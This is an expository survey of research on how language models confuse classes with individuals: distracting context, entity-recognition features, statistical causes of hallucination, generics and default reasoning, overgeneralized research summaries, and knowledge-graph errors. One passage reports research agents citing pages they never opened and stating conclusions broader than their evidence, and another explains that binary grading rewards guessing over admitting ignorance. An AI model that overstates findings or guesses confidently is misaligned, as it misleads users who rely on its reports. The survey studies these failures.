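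In prompts where the model had given the context's answer, blocking layers 17 and 24 lowered that answer's average probability from 25.5 to 13.1 percent, a drop of 12.4 points, compared with about 4.5 points for two random layers. The reverse intervention was less specific to these layers. It lowered the probability of the question's answer by 8.4 points at layers 17 and 24 and by 9.5 points at two random lower layers. However, it raised the probability of the context's answer by 4.7 points at layers 17 and 24, compared with 1.1 points at the random layers. Layers 17 and 24 are therefore important for bringing in the context, but they are not the only way it gets in, since more than half of the context-driven answers did not flip when they were blocked.

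### Copying as a rival explanation

A model can also give a wrong member of the right class by repeating one from earlier in the text. After "The mother tongue of Dominique Sanda is French", Llama-3 gives French as the original language of Puss in Boots. Cheng and colleagues treat copying as a special case of their mechanism, but a simple tendency to repeat earlier words would produce the same answer without using the class, and a copied "French" would meet both annotators' criteria. The Honda example is more informative because the model can't have copied "Japanese".

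Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, measured this tendency to repeat across 26 open models. One of their prompts puts "Paris is part of France" before the question "Which country is Tokyo in?" The context always uses the same relation as the question, so it contains a wrong member of the right class. Such contexts reduced the accuracy of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has not been trained to follow instructions, from 79.4 to 44.7 percent. For the instruction-trained version, accuracy fell only from 79.2 to 73.0 percent, and for the instruction-trained Mistral 7B it didn't fall at all.

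Copying seems to depend on a small part of the model. Attention is divided among many units called heads. When Liu and Chu switched off 2 to 4 percent of them, the boost a sentence gets from having appeared in the prompt fell by almost half. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads had almost no effect.

Larger models copied less in most of Liu and Chu's tests. On a set of opinion questions, however, the context also boosted sentences that were not in the prompt but had a similar style or topic. This boost was much smaller than the one for the repeated sentence, but it grew with model size. Liu and Chu interpret this as a sign that small models respond more to the exact words and large models more to the content. If that also holds for factual questions, copied errors should become rarer as models grow, but errors like "Japanese" may not.

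### Larger and newer models

Cheng and colleagues found little improvement with model size. In Llama-3 70B, a context-driven candidate was the first choice in 23.8 percent of prompts, compared with 25.2 percent in the 8B model. After a sentence about a BBC employee, the 70B model gave London as the place where Rudolf Lothar died. The researchers did not report layer readings for the 70B model. All their models were base models from 2023 and 2024, and Liu and Chu's results suggest that a modern chat model would make fewer such errors.

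Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024), in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, found related behaviour in 13 models and named it semantic leakage. The example in their title has the same form as the Honda case because the model has to name an occupation, and an irrelevant colour determines which one it names. According to *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), a 2025 follow-up study found more semantic leakage in larger models.

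The closest test on recent models, in Zhang, Koyejo and Yang's *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), put 10,000 tokens of random letter strings before benchmark questions. Across four benchmarks, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 changed by at most 0.9 percentage points and that of GPT-5.4 by at most 2.1. As with Llama-3, the changes on individual questions were larger than the averages. On the worst-affected tenth of SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, accuracy fell by 11.0 points for GPT-5.5, 27.4 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 51.6 for Mistral Large 3, after a correction for random variation between runs.

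Random letters have no country of origin, so a model can't take a feature from them as it does from Honda. Zhang and colleagues therefore show that answers can change without class-based misgeneralization. The same instability may explain some of the changed answers in the Llama-3 experiment, which had no meaningless context for comparison. Zhang and colleagues did not record whether the new wrong answers belonged to the right class. When they asked GPT-4.1 to reason step by step, the drop on the worst tenth of SimpleQA questions shrank from 11.8 to 7.6 points.

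Their results also cast doubt on the idea that instruction training solves the problem. On the worst-affected tenth of another benchmark, MMLU, the base version of Google's Gemma 4 12B dropped 24.5 points and the instruction-trained version dropped 40.7. Instruction training may make models better at ignoring a statement about Paris but more sensitive to strings of nonsense.

*When Context Misleads* (2026) tested models with examples that point toward a false answer, which is a harder test than irrelevant context. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best, giving answers that fit reality 55 percent of the time, while the other models scored between 14 and 45 percent. The prompts are partly at fault here, since a user who gives several examples usually wants the model to follow them.

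### When the model doesn't know the individual

Suppose instead that the prompt contains no distraction, and a user asks when Wilson Brown, a nonexistent basketball player, was born. The question still calls for a date, so a model can easily produce one. Whether it does depends partly on whether it recognizes the name.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of recognition inside Google's Gemma 2 models. They collected basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked the models for facts about each one. They labelled an entity "known" if the model got at least two facts right and "unknown" if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest.

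They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks each of a model's internal vectors into a small number of active features chosen from a very large set. For each feature, they calculated

separation score = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

A feature's score is the fraction of known names on which it is active minus the fraction of unknown names on which it is active. A feature that is active on 90 percent of known names and 5 percent of unknown ones scores 0.85. Reversing the subtraction gives high scores to features for unknown names. The researchers ranked features by their lowest score across the four types of individual to find those that work for every type.

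The best features were in the middle layers. One responds to names such as LeBron James and "12 Angry Men", and another to names such as Wilson Brown and "20 Angry Men". The two features can be sensitive to small changes in a name, since the second also responds to "Michael Joordan" and to "Turquoise Submarine" as the title of a Beatles song.

Ferrando and colleagues showed that these features affect behaviour by adding them to the model's vectors, which is called steering. In the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown individuals, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-name feature had a smaller, opposite effect. For example, it made the model invent an answer to a question about Wilson Brown that it declined without steering. The researchers used random features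 as a control. They found the same pattern in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, but with weaker effects.

Attention is part of the mechanism. Some heads in the later layers normally carry facts from the name to the end of the prompt, and they attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the unknown-name feature reduces this attention, even for a known name, and strengthening the known-name feature increases it. When the known-name feature is strengthened for Wilson Brown, the heads attend more to a name that has no facts attached.

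The model plausibly invents an answer because it can still get a class from the question, as in the layer readings from Llama-3, but the name gives it no basis for choosing a member. This is an inference from two separate lines of work. Ferrando and colleagues did not examine whether the invented answers belonged to the right class, and Cheng and colleagues did not sort their questions by whether the model knew the individual.

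### Is answering or refusing the default?

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) studies what Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B does when it lacks a fact. Of 784 questions, the model answered 235 correctly and 402 incorrectly, and refused to answer 147. For example, Rod Steiger won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony, but when asked who won, the model confidently names a different actor, which is the wrong member of the right class.

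All 147 refusals were on questions about events after the model's training data ended. The model also failed on 156 questions about earlier events but refused none of them. Its refusals therefore seem to depend much more on a cue, such as a recent year in the question, than on whether it has the fact. Nearly every question about later events named a year, so the cue was easy to find.

Kazei concludes that Qwen3-1.7B attempts an answer by default and refuses only as an exception. A search through 32,768 features supports this. It found one feature that marks the start of a refusal and mainly produces opening words such as "As of my knowledge cutoff", but no comparable feature for wrong answers. This suggests that the model produces right and wrong answers in the same way, and that it answers wrongly when it lacks the fact.

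Steering had similar results. Steering the model strongly away from refusal turned 77 percent of refusals into wrong answers and left 93 percent of correct answers correct. Steering it strongly toward refusal made every wrong answer begin with refusal wording, but only 30 percent ended as refusals. In the rest, the model opened with a phrase such as "As of 2024" and then answered anyway.

The autoencoder captured only about half of the variation in the model's vectors, which limits the search for features. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, found a different result with Gemma 2 9B. False and factual answers looked almost the same in the early layers and diverged sharply in the late ones, and a small number of features accounted for most of the difference. Those features may be specific to that model or to the questions they used.

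Kazei contrasts Qwen3-1.7B with Gemma 2 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the last two, on his reading of earlier work, refusal is the default and recognizing a name suppresses it. On this account, a model invents an answer when it mistakenly recognizes a name but has no facts about it. Ferrando and colleagues' results for Gemma 2 fit this account only partly. Refusals fell sharply when they removed the unknown-name direction from the model's weights, but a pure default should not need a signal that the name is unknown.

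The default probably depends on how developers train a model after it has learned to predict text. Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-1.7B answered about the same share of Kazei's questions correctly. But when asked about events after its training data, Llama refused 97.5 percent of the questions it didn't answer correctly, while Qwen refused a little over a third. Meta's training for the Llama 3 family included a stage that taught models to refuse questions they had been answering confidently and wrongly. These are all small models, so their behaviour doesn't show which default a much larger model has.

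### A birthday with no pattern to learn

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain on statistical grounds why a model would invent facts about individuals. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three are valid dates, so the model had the class right, but his birthday is in the autumn.

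Their argument starts from the idea that producing a valid statement is at least as hard as recognizing one. Any language model can serve as a recognizer: it accepts a statement if its probability is above a threshold and rejects it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues test this recognizer on a mixture of half true and half false statements and prove that

error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when recognizing − V/E − δ

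V is the number of acceptable responses to a question, E is the number of false ones, and δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training data. Training to predict text tends to make δ small.

Suppose Ana's birthday never appears in the training data. Ignoring leap years, there are 365 possible dates, and 364 are wrong. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the recognizer rejects every date, including the true one. It is wrong on all the true statements, which are half of the test, so its error rate is 1/2. The true date and "I don't know" are both acceptable responses, so V/E is 2/364. The formula then gives a minimum error rate of 99.5 percent for the model. The model's actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7 percent.

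Training the model on more data about other people would not help. The model can learn that birthdays are dates because every example follows that rule, but other people's birthdays don't reveal which date is Ana's. The theory considers only plausible responses, so it takes the right class for granted and explains why the model chooses the wrong member of it.

The next step is to estimate how often a model will face people like Ana. Kalai and colleagues use a method from Alan Turing. If many people in a sample appear only once, then a larger sample would probably contain many new people, so the share of statements about people who appear exactly once is an estimate of the chance that the next statement concerns somebody unseen. They call this share the singleton rate, *sr*. With N statements in the training data, the error rate of a model is, with a probability of at least 99 percent,

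error rate ≥ *sr* − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Suppose the training data contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million are about people who appear only once. The singleton rate is 0.20, the second term is 0.005 and the third is 0.015. A model with δ = 0 will then be wrong on at least 18.0 percent of birthdays. A companion result guarantees that some training method can keep the error rate to about 20.1 percent, so the lowest error rate such a model can achieve is close to the singleton rate.

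The result assumes that the facts are random and unconnected, which is reasonable for birthdays but less so for a person's native language, since a name gives some evidence about it. It also assumes a base model whose probabilities match its training data. A model that always outputs "I don't know" never gives a wrong birthday, and Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable.

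### Why a guess scores better than an admission

Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know" about Ana, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages this. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at Ana's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, so guessing is always the better choice. Of ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and one gave partial credit.

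This kind of grading also favours a particular instance over a true statement about a broader class. If the available evidence suggests that Ana was born in the autumn, "sometime in autumn" may be the most accurate answer, but a grader who requires a date will give it no points. "30 September" is probably false, but it could earn a point.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it must be to answer. For a required confidence of *t*, a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, or nine points at 90 percent. A random guess about Ana would then lose 8.97 points on average (1/365 − 9 × 364/365), so the model would do better to respond "I don't know." A model that is 95 percent sure would still gain half a point on average by answering.

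Kalai and colleagues base their claim about grading on an argument about incentives. They did not train a model under each grading scheme and compare the results. The contrast between Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-1.7B is consistent with their claim, because it suggests that training can change how often a model refuses while the number of correct answers stays about the same. But the two models differ in many other ways.

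### Invented kinds of fir

A model that gets a birthday wrong usually still gives a real date, but when a class is open-ended, it can also make up a member that doesn't exist. Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, found examples of this when they asked eight models to list, in Italian, types of 187 everyday things, such as dogs, firs and dressers. They call the listed items exemplars. Most exemplars are subclasses, as a Douglas fir is a kind of fir, rather than individuals.

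The researchers counted an exemplar as valid if it appeared at least once in a large collection of Italian web pages. Llama 3.1 70B did best, with 82 percent valid, and Mistral 7B did worst, with 53 percent. The average across models was 85 percent for foods and 52 percent for plants. Yet Llama 3.1 70B listed 26 real types of orchid, while the human participants produced five, so a model can list many real members of a class and still add invented ones.

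Many of the exemplars that failed the test extend a pattern from real names. Italian has *abete rosso* ("red fir") and *abete di Douglas* ("Douglas fir"), and Llama 3.1 70B added *abete bianco di Scozia* ("white Scotch fir") and *abete rosso di California* ("red California fir"). It went from a five-armed candelabrum to candelabra with other numbers of arms, including thirteen. It also listed oak-leaved and rosemary-leaved geraniums. As with birthdays, the pattern is easy to learn, but it isn't enough to tell which of the names that fit it refer to real things.

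However, something missing from a collection of web pages isn't necessarily invented. Pedrotti and colleagues say the red California fir has no counterpart in the world, but the California red fir, *Abies magnifica*, is a real tree. The oak-leaved geranium, *Pelargonium quercifolium*, is also a real plant. Other exemplars counted as invalid were ordinary descriptions that aren't false, such as a dresser for toys. The share of invalid exemplars therefore overstates how often the models invented things.

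## General statements applied to individuals, and single cases turned into general statements

A model that has no facts about an individual usually has many facts about the individual's class. If a user mentions only that Pip is a bird, a model can write about nests, feathers and flight, because its training text contains many statements such as "birds fly". Whether it should apply such a statement to Pip depends on what the statement means and on what else the user has said. Models also generalize from a few cases to a whole class, especially when they summarize research.

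### What a generic says about the members of a class

"Birds fly" is a generic. It has no quantifier, such as "all", "most" or "some", and it is true even though penguins can't fly. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025) explain in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* that linguists separate generics about what members of a kind are like from generics about the kind itself. "Potatoes contain vitamin C" describes individual potatoes. "The potato was first cultivated in South America" describes the crop, and it doesn't imply that a particular potato was ever in South America, just as "the dog is a species" doesn't imply that Rex is a species.

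A generic statement about a class can be true even if it is false of most members. "Ducks lay eggs" is true, yet male ducks and ducklings don't lay any. "Ducks are female" sounds wrong, although it applies to nearly the same ducks, as Allaway, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2024) note in *Exceptions, Instantiations, and Overgeneralization*. "Canadians are right-handed" also sounds wrong, although most Canadians are.

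Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, investigated what makes models accept some of these sentences and reject others. They started from a formula that a 2022 study had fitted to people's ratings of statements that attribute a property to a class:

A = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01(P × C)

A is how acceptable people find the generic, from −3 to 3. P is prevalence, the likelihood that a member of the class has the property, from 0 to 100. C is cue validity, how likely something with the property is to belong to the class, from −3 to 3.

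For a rare property (P = 10) with a cue validity of 0, the formula gives −1.41, so people would tend to reject the generic. If cue validity rises to 2.5, the result is 1.24 and they would tend to accept it. For a common property (P = 90), the same rise only moves the result from 1.79 to 2.44. The large effect of cue validity on rare properties explains why people accept "mosquitoes carry malaria". Few mosquitoes carry it, but an insect that does is very likely to be a mosquito.

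A conclusion about an individual depends on prevalence, not cue validity. The generic "mosquitoes carry malaria" is true, but knowing only that an insect is a mosquito gives little reason to believe that it carries malaria.

Abassy and colleagues collected ratings from twelve models, including two reasoning models from 2026, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash. The models combined prevalence and cue validity in the same direction as people, but less clearly. The two factors explained 55 percent of the variation in people's ratings and 3 to 42 percent in the models'. The models' ratings depended most on whether they judged the statement to be factually accurate. They still rejected up to a quarter of the statements they rated as accurate, so they did not simply equate a good generic with an accurate one. Most of the larger models rejected "Canadians are right-handed", as people do. The study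 did not test whether the models apply generics to individuals correctly.

Generics that are a poor guide to individuals seem to be fairly common. *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?* (2024) used three Mistral models to estimate which quantifier best fits generics in ordinary text. "All" and "most" each fitted about 40 percent of the sentences, and "some" fitted about 18 percent. These estimates depend on the models' own probabilities, so they may overstate the share for "all" if models tend to treat generics as universal.

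### A conclusion that new information can cancel

Suppose a reader learns the following facts about Pip in order:

1. Birds fly.
2. Pip is a bird.
3. Pip is a penguin, and penguins are birds that don't fly.

After the second fact, it is reasonable to conclude that Pip flies. After the third, the reader should instead conclude that Pip doesn't fly. The first conclusion was still reasonable at the time. Logicians call this default reasoning, and they call a conclusion defeasible if new information can cancel it.

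Deduction doesn't work this way. In classical logic, if a set of premises Γ implies a conclusion φ, then adding further premises Δ never removes it:

if Γ ⊢ φ, then Γ ∪ Δ ⊢ φ

If all birds fly and Pip is a bird, then Pip flies. A reader who discovers that Pip can't fly has to give up one of those premises. But if the first premise is the generic statement "birds fly", the reader can keep both and treat Pip as an exception.

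Only relevant information should cancel a default, such as the assumption that Pip, a bird, flies. Learning that Pip has a broken wing is a reason to doubt that Pip flies, even if no rule mentions broken wings, but learning that Pip is white, that whales swim or that some other bird has a broken wing is not.

### How well models draw default conclusions

Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested 28 models from 2023 and 2024 on 20 patterns of default reasoning. They wrote 20 questions for each pattern, with help from a language model, and asked for a yes or no answer. To check that models weren't relying on what they had read about real birds, the researchers also made versions with invented kinds, such as "zarpies live in the ocean". These examples show some of the patterns:

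| Premises | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| Birds fly. Tweety is a bird. Tweety doesn't fly. | Don't conclude that Tweety flies |
| Dogs are hairy. Dogs have four legs. Fido is a three-legged dog. | Fido is hairy |
| Quakers are pacifists. Republicans are not pacifists. Nixon is both. | No conclusion about whether Nixon is a pacifist |
| Sparrows are birds. Birds fly. | Sparrows fly |
| Adults have driving licences. Mary doesn't have one. | Mary isn't an adult |

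On the 15 patterns that the researchers considered uncontroversial, Claude 3 Opus answered 96.5 percent of questions correctly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 96.0 percent and the original GPT-4 93.5 percent. Seven models scored close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. The three Code Llama models, which Meta built for programming, scored between 6 and 23 percent. Size was a poor predictor of accuracy, since Google's Gemma 2 9B scored 92.7 percent and its 27B version 86.4 percent.

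Examples in the prompt greatly helped some of the weaker models. They raised Llama 2 Chat 7B's accuracy from 51 to 80 percent, but lowered Claude 3 Opus's by 7 points. Asking models to reason step by step usually made them worse. Among the 18 models that scored above 75 percent without this instruction, accuracy fell by an average of 11.1 points. Without three older chat models that lost between 33 and 42 points each, the average fall is 5.6 points. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o gained 17 points.

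The researchers read incorrect step-by-step answers from three models. Some answers treated exceptions as counterexamples to the generic statement, and others required strict deduction when the question asked for a reasonable inference. Today's reasoning models are trained to reason at length, so a drop in performance caused by a prompt in 2024 may not apply to them.

A model can also write that Pip flies after being told that Pip doesn't. This error seems less common when the contradiction is plain. When the premises explicitly stated that the individual lacked the property, the 28 models avoided the default conclusion 87 percent of the time on average.

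### Generics treated as universal statements

A model that takes "birds fly" to mean "all birds fly" will be too confident that a particular bird can fly. Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested for this with three versions of a question. Given that cats are cute and Chuck is a cat, can we reasonably infer that Chuck is cute? Does it deductively follow? Does it deductively follow if all cats are cute? The correct answers are yes, no and yes.

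On this simplest pattern, the models averaged 80 percent correct on the first question, 25 percent on the second and 75 percent on the third. They therefore accepted the deduction about as often from "cats are cute" as from "all cats are cute". Models that did well on the first question tended to do badly on the second.

The test shows that the models didn't reliably separate a default from a certainty, but it doesn't show why. They may read generics as universal statements, or they may take "deductively follows" to mean "is reasonable". Kirkpatrick and Sterken also suggest that some models answer yes regardless of the logic.

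Earlier work studied the same issue through exceptions and instantiations, which are cases where the generic holds. For the generic "birds fly", penguins are an exception and owls are an instantiation. Allaway, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *Penguins Don't Fly*, observed that databases of general knowledge rarely list either, so a program that uses them may conclude that a penguin can fly. They built a system that generated about 19,000 such examples for 650 generics. The 2024 study by Allaway and colleagues expanded this to about 370,000 examples for 17,000 generics and used them to test language models. The models tended to accept universal versions of generics, and mentioning exceptions did not entirely prevent this. They drew conclusions about members from generics but were less consistent in revising those conclusions after new information.

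Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2024), in *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?*, took generics that seven open models had accepted, mentioned an exception, and asked again whether the generic was true. Agreement fell in every model, but it also fell when the researchers mentioned a supporting example, such as owls, or something unrelated, such as the uses of a hoe. After an exception, four of the models rejected every generic in a set about unnamed properties, such as "birds have property P". This looks as if they read the generics as universal statements, since penguins refute "all birds fly" but not "birds fly". However, Mixtral 8x7B kept fewer than 10 percent of the unnamed-property generics even after a supporting example. Much of the change may therefore come from being asked twice with an extra sentence in between, and not from how the models interpret generics.

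### Findings about a sample that become claims about a class

A medical trial shows what happened to particular patients who took a particular dose for a particular time. Summarizing the result as "the drug is effective" turns it into a general claim about the drug. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, measured how often models do this. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full medical articles.

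One abstract reported that the weekly drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. It specified two doses and the patients' other treatments. The output of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B described the drug as an effective and safe treatment option for young people with the disease, and omitted the doses, the period and the comparison.

The researchers classified a conclusion as generalized if it did at least one of three things:

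- It used a generic instead of describing a specific or quantified group.
- It used the present tense. For example, "coffee did not increase" irregular heartbeats became "coffee does not increase" them.
- It recommended an action.

They then compared each summary with its source. The results for 100 medical abstracts were as follows:

| Text | Generalized conclusions, simple request | Generalized conclusions, request for accuracy |
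|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | 20% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Across the models told not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of a generalized conclusion were 1.9 times as high as with a simple request (95 percent confidence interval 1.1 to 3.3). Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that mentioning inaccuracies makes them more likely, as telling people not to think of an elephant makes them think of one, but they did not test this. Setting the temperature (the randomness of the output) to zero instead of 0.7 lowered the odds of a generalized conclusion by 76 percent.

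The researchers compared the models' summaries of the full articles with summaries of the same articles that experts had already written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they contained generalized conclusions. The odds of such a conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries. If 30 percent of the experts' summaries had contained one, this odds ratio would mean that about 68 percent of the models' summaries did.

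The study measures something broader than class-instance confusion, since a change of tense or a recommendation can widen a claim without replacing a case with a class. The most frequent change, though, was from a limited statement to a generic. The researchers compared the wording of the summaries with that of the papers and did not judge whether the evidence justified the broader claims. Some of the generalized summaries may therefore be true, but they still give users claims that the papers didn't make.

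### Newer systems

Two studies from 2026 suggest that the problem persists, although neither repeats the test of summaries. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 432 people and two models to rate 18 research conclusions, such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". On a five-point scale of how widely a generic conclusion applied, ChatGPT-5's ratings were 0.25 points higher than laypeople's, and DeepSeek-V3.1's were 0.53 points higher. Psychologists and biomedical researchers gave lower ratings than laypeople.

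The researchers also asked people and models how best to report that a treatment had worked in a study. Only 6 percent of people chose the generic, "XYZ is an effective treatment", while 64 percent preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52 percent of the time, often saying that it was confident and easy to understand. DeepSeek's choices were closer to people's. ChatGPT-5's preference fits the pattern in the earlier summaries, though a survey preference doesn't establish how a model will summarize a paper.

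*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examined long reports by seven systems that search for sources and cite them. For each main conclusion, one model looked for supporting evidence in the cited documents and another looked for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A judge model then scored the conclusion from 1 (faithful to the evidence) to 5. The paper treats scores of 3 or more as materially misleading. On questions about AI research, 27 percent of conclusions by GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3 or more, compared with 52 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 60 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93 percent for Gemini Deep Research.

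Some of these conclusions extended a result from particular cases to a whole class. One was that image models based on self-attention need far fewer parameters and are less prone to overfitting, although the evidence showed these advantages only in certain comparisons. The score also covers other faults, such as combining findings that nobody had tested together, so the percentages are not rates of overgeneralization. The judge was also stricter than the human annotator used to check it. Of the conclusions that the judge scored 3 or more, the annotator scored 62 percent that high.

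The systems wrote much of this without reading their sources in full. Sonnet 5 opened 2 percent of the pages it cited, and GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19 percent. Singha Roy and colleagues gave both models the full documents, instructions to calibrate their claims, or both. The share of conclusions scoring 3 or more changed as follows:

| Model | Web search only | With instructions | With full documents | With both |
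|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61% | 44% | 51% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29% | 26% | 23% | 12% |

An instruction can therefore help, even though the 2025 request for accuracy made most models worse. The two results are only loosely comparable because the models and measures differ. One plausible reason for the difference is that a general ban on inaccuracies doesn't mention scope, and a model can widen a claim without changing any number in it.

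### Traits of a group assigned to a person

If a user writes only that Maya is a nurse, and the model writes a profile describing her as caring and used to night shifts, it has treated a generic about nurses as a fact about Maya. Language models' training data contains many generics about people. In *MGEN*, Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues (2025) extracted over three million generics from web pages and academic papers in a collection made for training language models. Apart from words such as "the", the most common word in these generics was "people", and "women" and "children" were also frequent. "People" was not among the 50 most common words in a sample of the full documents.

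A good score on default reasoning doesn't show that a model avoids this error. In Kirkpatrick and Sterken's question about Mary, who has no driving licence, the expected answer is that she isn't an adult. The models gave the expected answer to questions of this form 80 percent of the time on average. That answer is correct in their test, which asks only what follows by default from the premises. But many adults have no licence, so a model that described Mary as a child for this reason outside the test would be making an unsupported claim.

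None of these studies measures how often models add such traits when nobody asks for an inference. Leidinger and colleagues left out generics about demographic groups and nationalities because of concerns about social bias, and Abassy and colleagues left social groups to future work. A direct test would give a model pairs of descriptions that differ only in the person's group, ask for a profile of each person, and count the added traits that differ between the two profiles.

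Repeating a reasonable guess can also misrepresent a group. About nine in ten people are right-handed, so "right-handed" is the best guess for any one Canadian. But a model that invents 100 Canadians and makes them all right-handed has described a population with no left-handers. When a user wants a realistic group, the model needs to reproduce the variation as well as the typical member.

### When the inference is reasonable

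Default reasoning is useful because people and models rarely have complete information. A vet who hears that a bird is coming in can reasonably prepare for one that flies without waiting for proof. People overgeneralize too. In experiments that Allaway and colleagues describe, people accepted "all ducks lay eggs" on about half of trials, and on almost 20 percent even when they had just judged that male ducks don't lay eggs. Peters and Chin-Yee found generalized conclusions in 54 percent of the 200 scientific abstracts they used, and they consider such conclusions legitimate when the evidence supports them.

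These points justify drawing default conclusions, but not presenting them as established facts. Expert summaries in *NEJM Journal Watch* did not significantly broaden their sources' claims, so a summary can be concise without doing so. Psychologists have also found that people often resist applying a default to an individual who is already an exception to another default.

An inference from a kind to an individual is reasonable if the property belongs to members rather than to the kind itself, most members have it, and nothing known about the individual suggests otherwise. The relevant class is the narrowest one with good information, so once a bird named Pip is known to be a penguin, the share of all birds that can fly no longer matters. The wording should also show where the conclusion comes from. If Pip's species is unknown, "Pip can probably fly, as most birds can" is fair. "Pip flies"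 in a profile of Pip is an unsupported claim, even if it turns out to be true, because readers will assume somebody observed it.

Whether a model should rely on a default also depends on how its output will be used. It can do so when suggesting a large cage for Pip, since the owner can easily correct it, but it should leave the field for flight blank when filling in Pip's medical record. Guesses about people call for more caution, because a guess based on a person's group may affect a job application or a diagnosis.

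Generalizing from cases to a class requires evidence that the cases represent the class. One beagle's fear of thunder is weak evidence about beagles in general, but a large trial with a varied sample may provide good evidence about a drug. When a model summarizes a study, its claims should be no broader than the source's. A short claim can still include who took part, what the researchers compared and how long the study lasted.

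## Individuals recorded as classes in ontologies and knowledge graphs

A database entry about an individual usually can't include a hedge such as "probably", as a sentence can. An editor who adds Yale to a knowledge graph has to choose a relation between Yale and the class university, and that choice determines which questions the database can answer.

### What one wrong link does

Suppose an editor builds a small graph and gets Yale's relation wrong:

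- Princeton is an instance of research university.
- Research university is a subclass of university.
- University is a subclass of organization.
- Yale is a subclass of university (it should be an instance).

The graph also gives founding dates, 1746 for Princeton and 1701 for Yale.

To list universities, a program looks for items connected to university by one instance-of link followed by any number of subclass-of links. Patel-Schneider and Doğan explain that people who query Wikidata have to write this pattern themselves, because Wikidata doesn't draw inferences from its links. The program finds Princeton, which is an instance of research university, a subclass of university, but it misses Yale because Yale has no instance-of link.

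| Question | Answer with the correct link | Answer with the wrong link |
|---|---|---|
| Which universities are there? | Princeton, Yale | Princeton |
| How many universities are there? | 2 | 1 |
| Which universities date from before 1750? | Princeton, Yale | Princeton |
| What kinds of university are there? | Research university | Research university, Yale |
| Is Yale an organization? | Yes | Unknown |

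The graph contains Yale's correct founding date, but a search for old universities misses Yale. The graph also doesn't imply that Yale is an organization, because recording Yale as a class implies only that any instance of Yale would be an organization, and Yale has no instances. Automatic checks miss Yale too. If every university must have an address, a check will report a missing address for Princeton but not for Yale.

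A user who notices that Yale is missing might loosen the query to include subclass-of links. The list would then contain Princeton, Yale and research university. The query can't exclude research university and keep Yale, because both are recorded as subclasses of university.

One wrong link can also make later mistakes worse. Suppose Yale has been wrongly entered as a subclass of university, and another editor then enters Yale Law School as an instance of Yale instead of a part of it. An instance of a subclass is also an instance of the class above it, so the list of universities now includes the law school but not Yale.

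### How GPT-3.5 listed Yale as a subcategory

Funk and colleagues met this error in 2023 while testing whether GPT-3.5 could build an ontology by itself. Their program started from one broad class, such as animals or buildings, and repeated a loop:

1. Ask whether the class has any generally accepted subcategories.
2. If it does, ask for the most important ones.
3. Ask for a short description of each.
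4. Ask the model four questions to check each proposed subcategory.
5. Add the ones that pass to the hierarchy, and start again from each of them.

In the second step, the program requested only the first word or word fragment of the list, 100 times, with high randomness. It kept the openings that came up at least a minimum number of times (5 to 20, depending on the topic) and requested a full list beginning with each one. This helped find the model's most probable answers, since OpenAI's interface did not provide the probabilities.

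The researchers describe four types of error, roughly from most to least frequent:

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| A shortened name leads off the topic | Apple as a kind of tree, then iPad as a kind of apple |
| The model keeps adding descriptive words | Underwater resource management games |
| The subcategory is false | Fungi as a kind of non-flowering plant |
| The relation is wrong | Yale as a kind of Ivy League university, toes as a kind of feet |

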